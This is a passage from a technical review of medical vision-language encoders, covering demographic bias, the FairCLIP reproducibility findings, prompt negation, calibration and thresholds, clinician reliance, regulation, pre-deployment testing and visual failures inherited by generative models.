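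Disease prevalence and severity also differ between groups. Young patients with a finding may tend to have milder cases, which are harder to see. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, resampled their test data to balance race, age and disease rates. An image-only encoder still performed unequally across groups. For Black patients, its performance on pleural effusion, measured as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was about 11% below average. The labels don't record severity, so resampling can't correct for it.

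### Ranking or threshold

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether such gaps come from poor ranking or from shifted scores. They trained 117 classifiers on frozen embeddings, one for each combination of 13 chest findings and nine encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and BiomedCLIP. They gave each classifier a single threshold, set to detect 80% of the positive images in the validation data.

| Number of classifiers with a significant difference between racial groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | All hospitals together |
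|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 107 | 54 | 117 |
| Share of ill patients detected | 0 | 0 | 70 |

In the typical classifier, the false-positive rates of the highest and lowest racial groups differed by 12 percentage points in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. The AUROC differences appeared only in data pooled across hospitals, which had different mixes of patients. A gap between groups in pooled data may therefore be a gap between hospitals, and encoders readily pick up signs of which hospital an image came from.

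The underdiagnosis disparity for race, the difference between groups in the share of ill patients detected, was not statistically significant within either hospital. But ill patients are much rarer than healthy ones, so this test is less able to detect a disparity than one based on healthy patients. Other results suggest that the classifiers' scores are shifted between groups, so that groups with lower scores have fewer false positives but more missed findings. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median classifier detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients, with false-positive rates of 13% and 28%, respectively. In the MIMIC-CXR data, the group with the fewest false positives also had the most missed findings in 60 of the 117 classifiers, compared with about 29 expected by chance.

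The AUROC results don't prove that the encoders rank all racial groups equally well. In MIMIC-CXR, the median difference was 0.06, but a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. Lotfinia and colleagues also used trained classifiers, while Yang and colleagues compared text prompts directly.

The results for age were different. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers, and false-positive rates differed in 116. This agrees with Sourget and colleagues, who found gaps mainly by age in six encoders. Changing the threshold can't fully remove the age gaps because they also affect how well the classifiers rank patients, which is what AUROC measures.

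### What an embedding reveals about the patient

Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on CheXzero's embeddings to predict patients' sex, age and race. They tested it on 480 MIMIC-CXR images balanced by these characteristics. The AUROC was 0.92 for female sex, 0.94 for an age of 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black race and 0.83 for Black women. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, guessed the same characteristics from the X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race.

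The comparison was uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no training in the task. Still, the comparison shows that X-ray embeddings contain demographic information that doctors don't normally see.

A diagnosis needn't use the racial information in an embedding, as Sourget and colleagues point out. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the first for signs of disease and the second for race. A probe can predict race perfectly from the second coordinate. A classifier with coefficients (1, 0) doesn't use that coordinate, while one with coefficients (1, −0.2) lowers the score of everyone with a high value for it. Both classifiers receive the same embedding, but only the second can turn racial information into a gap in errors between racial groups.

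In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied Rad-DINO, an image-only encoder. They found no consistent link between how strongly it encoded race and how large its diagnostic gaps were between patient groups. Features from its early layers predicted race with an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.95 for late layers, yet the early layers produced the largest gaps. However, they compared groups only by AUROC, which would not reveal a shift in scores between groups.

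Lotfinia and colleagues measured racial gaps in false-positive rates within hospitals. The median gap was 9.3 points for classifiers built on a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing about patients or disease, and 9.2 points for the trained public encoders. Such a gap can therefore arise without learned racial information, although even random features may carry some information about the patient.

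### FairCLIP and its loss term

The best-known attempt to reduce these gaps in an image-text encoder is the fine-tuning method in *FairCLIP* by Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024), who also released a dataset of 10,000 patients. Each patient has a scan of the back of the eye, a clinical note and a diagnosis for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness. Of these patients, 7,690 are white, 1,491 are Black and 819 are Asian.

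FairCLIP adds a fairness term to the usual contrastive loss:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\sum_{a}d(D,D_a)$$

D is the distribution of similarity scores between patients' scans and their own notes, and D_a is the same distribution for group a. The function d is the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the scores in one set must move to match another. If a group's scores are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28 and the overall scores are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32, each score has to move by 0.04, so the distance is about 0.04. The weight λ controls how much the fairness term counts.

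This term makes scans match their notes about equally well in every group. But a zero-shot diagnosis depends on whether the scan matches "glaucoma" better than "non-glaucoma", which the term doesn't compare. It also combines ill and healthy patients, so a group can have the right overall distribution and still have too many missed cases.

*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to reproduce FairCLIP's results. The researchers found that FairCLIP's published code didn't implement its formula. The code divided each group's scores by their sum and also calculated the scores differently from the formula. It also used the test set to choose the best version of the model, which tends to make results look better than they are. Bakker and colleagues ran both the original method and a corrected version, using the validation set to choose the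 model.

Two later papers compared their own methods with FairCLIP. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) tested it on the glaucoma data, and *AdFair-CLIP* (Yi, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested it on chest X-rays. The table shows zero-shot results by race. The last column gives the largest difference between groups in either the true-positive or the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

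| Test | AUROC, CLIP → FairCLIP | Largest gap, CLIP → FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 0.678 → 0.702 | 15.1 → 10.5 |
| Luo and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 0.678 → 0.699 | 10.8 → 18.3 |
| Bakker and colleagues, original method | 0.701 → 0.663 | 12.1 → 14.9 |
| Bakker and colleagues, corrected method | 0.701 → 0.595 | 12.1 → 12.8 |
| Elhabebe and colleagues | 0.684 → 0.665 | 13.0 → 8.5 |
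| Yi and colleagues, chest X-rays | 0.839 → 0.851 | 15.8 → 9.0 |

Even in the original paper, the racial gap grew in the larger model. Bakker and colleagues found that the fairness term reduced the distance it was designed to minimize. With the original method, that distance fell from about 12,000 to 31 for Black patients on the paper's scale. But neither AUROC nor the gaps improved consistently, and the results varied widely between training runs. The corrected method did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning for gender, the attribute the researchers had used to tune its settings.

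The results are especially uncertain for the smallest groups. Of the patients, 1.7% preferred Spanish, which would be about 34 of the 2,000 test patients. When Bakker and colleagues used the original method to reduce gaps between language groups, AUROC for Spanish speakers fell from 0.628 to 0.509, close to chance.

### Hiding demographic information during training

Yi and colleagues' AdFair-CLIP trains a second network to predict race or sex from the image and text features. The encoders learn to match images with reports while making that prediction harder. On chest X-rays, this reduced the largest racial gap from 15.8 to 6.0 points and raised AUROC from 0.839 to 0.851. The test set had only 450 images, or about 30 for each combination of race and disease, so one patient could change a group's detection rate by more than three points.

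FairEnc also changes the text. The glaucoma notes often mention race, sex or age, so training on them encourages the image encoder to detect these characteristics in the scan. Elhabebe and colleagues used a language model to write one version of each note without these details and five with random ones. They trained the text encoder to give all versions of a note similar embeddings, and trained the image encoder to keep demographic information out of its embeddings. The largest racial gap fell from 13.0 to 7.0 points, and AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.740.

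With linear probes trained on 1,158 eye photographs from Egypt, FairEnc had the smallest gaps by sex and age, but several other methods had a higher AUROC. So its combined gain in fairness and accuracy on the original data didn't carry over to a new country and type of camera.

Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders on X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, then built classifiers on those encoders. Removing demographic terms from the reports made little difference to the racial gap in false-positive rates. The median gap within hospitals was 9.2 points with the terms removed and 10.2 with a sentence naming the patient's race, sex and age group added. Training encoders on equal numbers of patients from each racial category didn't narrow the gap, which was 9.6 points compared with 8.9 for the natural mix. According to *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*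 (2025), full fine-tuning on balanced data made the medical encoder GLoRIA fairer but the other models tested less fair.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding demographic information to the query, with prompts such as "The female patient has pneumonia". This shrank CheXzero's gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

In their review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Mehda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) conclude that fine-tuning doesn't remove bias from the original matching of images and text, so developers should concentrate on pretraining. For race and sex, the results of Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that checking the threshold in each group is an easier first step. None of their changes to pretraining removed the racial gap.

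### Skin photographs and tissue slides

Lotfinia and colleagues also trained eight classifiers to recognise malignant skin lesions. Two used MONET and DermLIP, image-text encoders for dermatology. The classifiers did not differ significantly between skin types in AUROC, false-positive rate or the share of cancers detected. But only 689 of the 5,000 test images with a recorded skin type showed the two darkest types, and an AUROC difference of less than about 0.07 could easily have gone unnoticed. These results are therefore only weak evidence that the classifiers work equally well on dark skin.

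Here too, false-positive rates varied widely with age, differing by a median of 32 points between the highest and lowest age groups. Seven of the eight classifiers also detected significantly different shares of cancers in men and women.

Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work on tissue slides that found differences between patient groups, but they didn't test any slides themselves. Tests on slides should compare groups within each hospital, because the strong hospital signatures in these embeddings could otherwise be mistaken for differences between patients.

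### Equal errors or accurate probabilities

When a model ranks two groups equally well but gives one of them lower scores, separate thresholds can equalise the error rates without retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining this option first, though they didn't test it. Hospitals would need to know each patient's group, and thresholds set for sex and race separately might still leave a gap for Black women. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter that reduced a racial underdiagnosis gap by setting a threshold for each X-ray view, which doesn't require recording race.

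The choice is harder when the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones more reliably in one group than in another, as often happens with age. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients both over 80 and under 40, but misses 10% of ill patients in the older group and 25% in the younger. Lowering the threshold for younger patients would find more disease but cause more false alarms. Raising it for older patients could equalise the miss rates at 25%, but the model would then miss more ill older patients without helping anyone under 40.

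Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can lead to very different rates of missed diagnoses between groups. Suppose a sign appears on the X-rays of 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups, and the model has no other evidence. If 30% of the first group are ill, a patient with the sign has a 72% chance of disease. If 10% of the second group are ill, the chance is 40%. If the model flags only patients whose chance of disease is above 50%, it misses 40% of ill patients in the first group and all of them in the second.

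The model could detect 60% of the ill patients in the second group by treating the sign as positive in that group too, but most of the people it flagged there would be healthy. A hospital that considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm might accept that and use a 30% threshold for everyone. Both groups would then have the same false-negative rate, with no change to the encoder.

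## From similarity score to clinical decision

Before a similarity score can affect a patient's treatment, someone has to word the labels, convert the scores into a probability, set a threshold, decide what the doctor sees and specify what should happen next. A mistake at any of these steps can harm patients even if the encoder works well.

Suppose an emergency department's system gives a chest X-ray a similarity score of 0.30 with "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and 0.29 with "no pneumothorax". (The numbers are invented.)

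### Choosing the words

CheXzero diagnoses each disease by comparing the X-ray with a positive and a negative prompt, as *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes. The result therefore depends on how well the encoder handles negation, and contrastive encoders often handle it badly. CheXzero's high AUROCs show that even small differences in score can rank patients well if they are consistent, but rewording a prompt can easily erase a gap of 0.01.

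One remedy is to average the score over many wordings of the prompt. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026) uses 12 to 17 prompts for each answer, such as "improving" or "stable", because a single template can give unstable results. If each wording independently shifts the score by about 0.02, averaging over 13 wordings reduces the typical shift to 0.02/√13, or about 0.006.

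Averaging across prompts doesn't remove errors that the prompts share. The prompts for a stable collapsed lung include "No increase in size of pneumothorax" and "No evidence of expanding pneumothorax". An encoder that ignores "no" could give both a high score when the collapse is growing.

Swapping medical near-synonyms in a prompt can also change the results. *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design* (2025) tested three prompts for abnormal tissue that differed only in whether they used "dysplasia", "atypia" or "precancerous". The best term varied between models, so a hospital can't assume that a prompt tuned for one encoder will suit another. Some of the variation may be legitimate, since cells can look atypical without being precancerous.

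Abbasi and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how wording affects results on chest X-rays. They found a 15-point gap between negated and positive wording for the original CLIP, though ordinary rewording probably matters less. Developers should still choose the wording before they look at the test data, because trying twenty prompts on the test images and reporting the best will give a result that is too optimistic.

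### Zero-shot use, probes and fine-tuning in BiomedCLIP

A hospital with labelled images can train a classifier instead of using prompts. Sadman, Zulkernine and Kwan (2025), in *Interpreting Biomedical VLMs on High-Imbalance Out-of-Distributions*, compared three ways of using BiomedCLIP on chest X-rays from Indiana that the encoder hadn't been trained on: zero-shot, with a linear probe, and with full fine-tuning, which trains the image encoder together with the new classification layer.

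They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged patients who have the finding) and sensitivity (the share of patients with the finding whom the model flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

The table gives F1 scores for some of the 14 labels, along with each label's number of cases in the whole collection if the paper's text states it.

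| Finding | Cases | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 2,400 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Lung opacity | 516 | 0.314 | 0.177 | 0.354 |
| Enlarged heart | 415 | 0.216 | 0.421 | 0.490 |
| Pneumonia | – | 0.042 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | – | 0.135 | 0.410 | 0.091 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 49 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
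| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 31 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Pneumothorax | 20 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.000 |

Used zero-shot, BiomedCLIP predicted every label too often and never produced exactly the right set of labels for an X-ray. Its F1 for "no finding" was 0.749, about what a program would get by giving that label to every case. If the 2,400 "no finding" cases are out of the collection's 3,955 reports, such a program would have a precision of 61% and a sensitivity of 100%, for an F1 of about 0.76. Full fine-tuning gave an F1 only slightly higher than that.

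Neither kind of training helped much with the rarest findings. An F1 of zero means the fine-tuned model didn't correctly flag a single patient. But a model trained on very few cases tends to give everyone a low probability, so it may still have ranked these patients fairly well, and a lower threshold might have found some of them. The test set held a fifth of the data, with about four collapsed lungs, so the differences between F1 scores of 0.000, 0.021 and 0.040 mean little. The labels are also uncertain, because software extracted them from the reports with about 80% accuracy.

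Some findings are hard to separate because they look alike. For example, pneumonia often appears on an X-ray as consolidation. To see how well the embeddings separate the findings, Sadman and colleagues divided the average distance between X-rays with different findings by the average distance between X-rays with the same finding. Fine-tuning raised this ratio from 1.51 to 1.78. The linear probe left it at 1.51 because it doesn't change the encoder.

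It isn't clear which method did best overall. The paper reports average F1 scores of 0.105 for zero-shot use, 0.183 for the probe and 0.235 for fine-tuning. But the 14 individual scores it lists for each method average 0.14, 0.20 and 0.17, which would put the probe first. The probe also took less than half as long to train as fine-tuning, so it is a sensible first choice for a hospital with a few hundred examples of a finding. If the hospital has only twenty examples, it mainly needs more data.

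### Turning the score into a probability

With a scale factor of 100, the softmax turns the scores of 0.30 and 0.29 into a 73% probability of a collapsed lung. But such probabilities are often poorly calibrated, as Sourget and colleagues found for chest X-ray encoders.

Developers can correct this by fitting a curve to patients whose diagnoses are known. With d for the difference between the two scores, a common choice is

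$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,d+b)}}$$

where a and b are the numbers that best match the observed outcomes. Suppose the fit gives a = 200 and b = −2. The patient's d is 0.01, so the probability is 50%.

That 50% is valid only where the disease is as common as it was in the data used for the fit. Suppose 30% of those patients had a collapsed lung, compared with 3% in the emergency department. The odds of disease before the X-ray are then about 14 times lower, so b has to fall by log 14, or about 2.6. The same pair of scores that gave 73% and then 50% now gives the patient a probability of 7%.

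Even this correction assumes that ill patients look equally ill in both places. If the emergency department sees more small collapses, its ill patients will score lower, and the developers will have to refit the curve on local patients.

### Setting a threshold when few patients are ill

Zero-shot classification has a built-in threshold. In the example, the system flags every patient for whom d is above zero. Nobody chose that threshold for its error rates, which may explain why BiomedCLIP flagged so many patients.

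Choosing a threshold deliberately means weighing the harm of missed cases against that of false alarms. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a patient is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The patient with a probability of 7% would be just above this threshold.

When few patients are ill, most alarms can be false even if the test is good. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the test detects 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). It finds 27 ill patients and misses 3. It also flags 97 of the 970 healthy patients, so only 27 of the 124 alarms, or 22%, are true.

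In a second hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the test misses 30% of the ill instead of 10%. The table shows two versions of this group. In one, the false-alarm rate is the same as before. In the other, the model ranks patients about as well as in the first group but gives them lower scores, which also cuts the false-alarm rate to about 2%.

| Per 1,000 patients | First group | Second group, same false-alarm rate | Second group, lower scores |
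|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| Ill patients missed | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 97 | 97 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 22% | 18% | 52% |

The higher miss rate adds six missed patients per thousand, which doctors who see only the alarms may not notice. In the last column, the alarms look much more reliable than in the first group, although the test misses three times as many ill patients.

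Whether the test is worth using depends on what an alarm leads to. One way to measure this is the net benefit, which counts the ill patients found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how bad they are:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{TP}}{N}-\frac{\text{FP}}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms, N is the number of patients, and p_t is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 5%, each false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a true alarm. The test in the first group then has a net benefit of about 22 per 1,000 patients, compared with −21 for flagging everyone and 0 for flagging nobody. This threshold would suit an alarm that only makes a radiologist look at the X-ray sooner. If an alarm led to a risky procedure, doctors might want a probability of at least 25% before acting. Each false alarm would then count a third as much as a true alarm,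 and the same test would have a net benefit of −5 per 1,000 patients, which is worse than having no test.

### How clinicians use the output

A doctor can overrule the model, but may also accept its errors. In the randomised survey study *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians at several centres to diagnose patients from written cases. Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations than when they worked alone, and 11.3 points lower when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Image-based explanations, which were meant to help clinicians notice the model's errors, didn't restore their accuracy.

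The model wasn't a CLIP-type encoder, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients than with written cases. But the clinicians saw the model's predictions and explanations, not its architecture, so the risk probably applies to any model that presents its output similarly.

An average can hide this harm. Suppose a model raises accuracy by 4.4 points for 90% of patients but is biased against the other 10%, for whom accuracy falls by 11.3 points. Average accuracy still rises by 2.8 points, so the system would look successful in a trial that reported only the average.

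Later trials with deliberately biased imaging models are hard to find, but there is some evidence about the effect of explanations. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with heat maps as well. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the first gain may come from practice.

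The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for trust. High trust is useful only if the maps help clinicians recognise wrong predictions, which a survey can't test.

In the BiomedCLIP study, the zero-shot encoder produced heat maps that closely matched the regions a radiologist had marked, even though its labels were often wrong. Fine-tuning improved scores on common findings but made the maps vaguer. The comparison was by eye and used only 15 annotated X-rays. Still, a doctor who sees a map centred on a real abnormality could easily take it as support for a wrong diagnosis.

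Even a correct output has no effect unless someone acts on it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, therefore starts its checklist with the question of what decision the tool changes. If a system only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, a radiologist still sees a case the system missed, but later. If the hospital lets the system clear X-rays without a radiologist reading them, the same error can result in an ill patient being sent home.

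### What regulators ask

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. Its most relevant document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued that January on what developers should submit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising it was one of the agency's top priorities for the coming fiscal year. Even when final, its recommendations will not be binding.

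The draft covers most of the steps above. It asks developers to explain how they chose any thresholds and calibrated any outputs. It also asks them to report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, with confidence intervals that account for multiple images from the same patient. For software that helps doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device.

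Developers who start from a pre-trained model should also specify what data it was trained on. This could be difficult for anyone building on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data isn't public.

The draft is less demanding about small groups. Unless a developer makes a specific claim about a group, the study needs only "reasonable numbers of patients" from that group, which may be too few to detect a large gap in miss rates. But FDA warns that telling users about a serious risk to one group may not be enough to control that risk. FDA also says in the draft that poorly designed explanations could significantly mislead users, which fits the results of Jabbour and colleagues.

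For devices that resemble one already on the market, the FDA generally doesn't require a plan to monitor performance after release. However, developers can get some updates approved in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the final August 2025 guidance on getting this approval. A developer of a zero-shot system would be wise to treat the prompts as part of the device, since rewording one can change every patient's score.

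The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, a category that includes medical devices in the original Act.

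It is hard to tell whether any FDA-authorised device uses a contrastive image-text encoder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026), FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. But FDA says that its public list is incomplete and that the published summaries leave out most of what developers submit. FDA has also said it will explore ways to label devices built on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

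At least one company, Aidoc, sells such devices. It has announced FDA clearance for software built on its CARE1 foundation model and, in January 2026, for 11 more uses in sorting urgent scans. Aidoc didn't say in these announcements whether the model includes an image-text encoder. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

### Tests before deployment

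A hospital can check for many of these failures itself. It should first write down the encoder version, prompts, scale factor and threshold it will use, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. Each test in the table checks for a particular failure.

| Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Reword each prompt ten ways and count the decisions that change | Results that depend on one lucky wording |
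| Replace "no" with a positive description | An encoder that disregards negation |
| Compare predicted probabilities with outcomes in local patients | Probabilities that are too close to 50% or fitted where the disease was more common |
| Measure miss and false-alarm rates in each patient group at the chosen threshold | Lower scores in one group, which AUROC can hide |
| Compare untreated ill patients with healthy patients who have drains or other equipment | Recognising the treatment instead of the disease |
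| Cover or change the writing on images | Decisions based on labels, side markers or hospital marks |
| Shift colour and brightness, and image the same tissue slide on several scanners | Dependence on lighting, staining or equipment |
| Compare results within each hospital with the pooled result | A hospital's signature that passes for a sign of disease |
| Submit the wrong body part or an unreadable image | Confident answers to unsuitable images |
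| Count images rejected by a quality filter as errors | A filter that improves the results by removing difficult cases |
| Give clinicians correct outputs, wrong outputs and none | Clinicians who follow the model into errors |
| Run the system on new patients without showing anyone the output | Faults in the live data that archived images don't have |

The tests with reworded prompts and edited images should come first because they take the least work. A few hundred archived images are enough to reveal a serious problem. An edit can damage real evidence of disease, so someone with medical training should check the edited images.

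The group comparison needs far more patients. To estimate a miss rate of about 20% to within 10 points either way, a hospital needs around 60 ill patients in each group, or about 2,000 patients per group if 3% are ill. The hospital can save effort by adding known cases from its archive, but it has to recalculate the share of alarms that are correct using the real disease rate.

The wrong outputs in the test with clinicians should include the kinds of error that the earlier tests found. The hospital could also test whether the explanations matter by scrambling some of them without telling the doctors, as the researchers did for ten cases in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. If doctors are just as confident with scrambled explanations as with real ones, the explanations aren't helping them judge the model.

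Monitoring has to continue after deployment, and it should include patients the test doesn't flag as well as those it does. In the earlier example, 3 of the 876 unflagged patients in the first group have the condition, as do 9 of the 960 in the second group, where scores are lower. If radiologists rechecked 200 random unflagged X-rays from each group, they would expect to find about one missed patient in the first and two in the second, too few to tell the groups apart. Checking which unflagged patients later received the diagnosis would cover everyone except those who went to another hospital.

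## What robots, search tools and generative models inherit

Many systems use an image-text encoder's output to write an answer, move a robot arm or choose training data for another model, without ever showing anyone a similarity score. Whether a fault in the encoder affects the result depends partly on whether the encoder has lost information or only made a misleading cue prominent.

Let E(x) be everything the encoder passes on about picture x, q a question, and f the rest of the system. If two pictures get the same output, the system must give the same answer for both:

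$$E(x_1)=E(x_2)\ \Rightarrow\ f(E(x_1),q)=f(E(x_2),q)$$

If an X-ray and its mirror image had the same vectors, no language model could use those vectors to tell which lung had collapsed. A misleading cue is easier to fix than missing information because later layers can learn to ignore the cue, as the retrained melanoma classifier largely did with red skin. But they are likely to learn this only if their own training data includes cases where the cue misleads.

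Information missing from the final embedding may still reach a generative model, because most of these models use the vectors for individual image patches. Yang and colleagues, who compared 70 encoders, note that pooling the patches into one vector can discard fine detail. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) cites earlier work that traced some of CLIP's apparent limits to this pooling and to its weak text encoder. A generative model that uses the patch vectors and has its own language model avoids both problems.

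### Pictures that CLIP embeds alike

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that generative models inherit CLIP's faults. They searched two image collections for image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which is trained without captions. They wrote questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly.

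People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get both questions in a pair right 25% of the time, and every model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. A model that can't tell the two pictures in a pair apart would do worse than guessing, because it would give the same answer to both questions when the right answers differ. A model that favoured one answer regardless of the picture would fail in the same way, but Tong and colleagues swapped the answer options and concluded that the problem was visual.

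They sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation and counting, and built a version for encoders. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matched 19.3% of these pairs correctly, and the best encoder matched 39.3%. The test puts OpenAI's model at a disadvantage because that model was used to help select the pairs. For LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP encoders, accuracy by question type correlated with CLIP's at more than 0.7. This is modest evidence that they inherit CLIP's weaknesses, since there are only nine types, some may be hard for any model, and each has only 15 pairs in the encoder test. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the scores for single types, because one pair changes a score by 6.67 percentage points.

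Changing the encoder's output provides more direct evidence. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2 features into LLaVA's visual input, the model answered questions about visual details better but followed instructions less well. Alternating vectors from the two encoders, instead of adding them together, improved the answers without making the model worse at following instructions.

However, CLIP may still encode the difference between two pictures whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.95, even if that difference goes unused. Two vectors of length one with this cosine are about 0.32 apart, so a text embedding in the right direction could give the pictures scores that differ by that much. The scores for "melanoma" and "benign mole" in the earlier example differed by only 0.02.

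### Information that reaches the language model

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that generative models often failed at simple drawing tasks about pairs of circles and crossing lines. Linear probes on the visual features of two small generative models solved these tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, although the probes had the advantage of being trained on them.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this is. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in everyday photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether the visual vectors inside its language model still supported the right answer. These vectors come before the question in the input, so they can't contain information from the question.

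The probe found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for the probe's own mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also ran it on pictures in which they had made the evidence harder to see. With M = 1 if the probe finds the evidence in an error and M₋ for its result on the altered picture, the share of errors with usable evidence is at least

$$1-\frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}$$

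Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20% of errors, and in 80% after the alteration. If the probe reports missing evidence at least 80% of the time when the evidence really is missing, then evidence is missing in at most 0.20/0.80, or 25%, of errors. At least 75% of errors are therefore failures to use evidence that is present. The actual lower bounds on this share were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

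The probe was given the object's outline, while the model had to find the object, so some of these errors may be failures to locate it. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't. Colour, material and shape are also easy to name. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), generative models use visual information much better when they can attach a name to it, though fine-tuning on a task reduces this dependence. The results may therefore not extend to features that are harder to name, such as an unusual texture on a scan.

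Newer models still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks and attributed 53% to perception, such as missing a decisive visual cue. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three other models all judged that a person was looking at the viewer, when the person's head faced forward but the eyes were turned to the left. These results don't show that the encoders caused the mistakes, because a model can misreport what is visible even if its encoder has captured it. Models from different companies may also share mistakes because they were trained on similar data.

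### Choosing "no consolidation" when it is there

Medical generative models have their own problem with negation. *CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them choose which finding was present on a chest X-ray. The options included the correct finding, its denial and another finding, for example "consolidation", "no consolidation" and "atelectasis". In a control version, the wrong options were two findings that the patient didn't have, and no option contained a negation.

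| Model | Chose the denial, out of 235 questions | Accuracy with the denial, 210 questions | Accuracy in the control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 153 | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 153 | 30.0% | 46.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 105 | 51.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 62.4% | 45.7% |

On a larger set of 135,754 questions, MedGemma 4B and Qwen chose the denial more than 62% of the time, but the medical model LLaVA-Med never chose it in the smaller test. GPT-4o did worse in the control version, perhaps because "no consolidation" is easy to rule out when the question is about what is present.

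The image encoder can't have caused the difference between the last two columns, because it received the same X-rays in both cases and didn't receive the answer options. These models don't use CLIP's text encoder, so the bias toward "no" must arise in the language model or in how it combines text and image. But MedGemma 4B got 43% of the control questions wrong, and the image encoder may have contributed to those errors.

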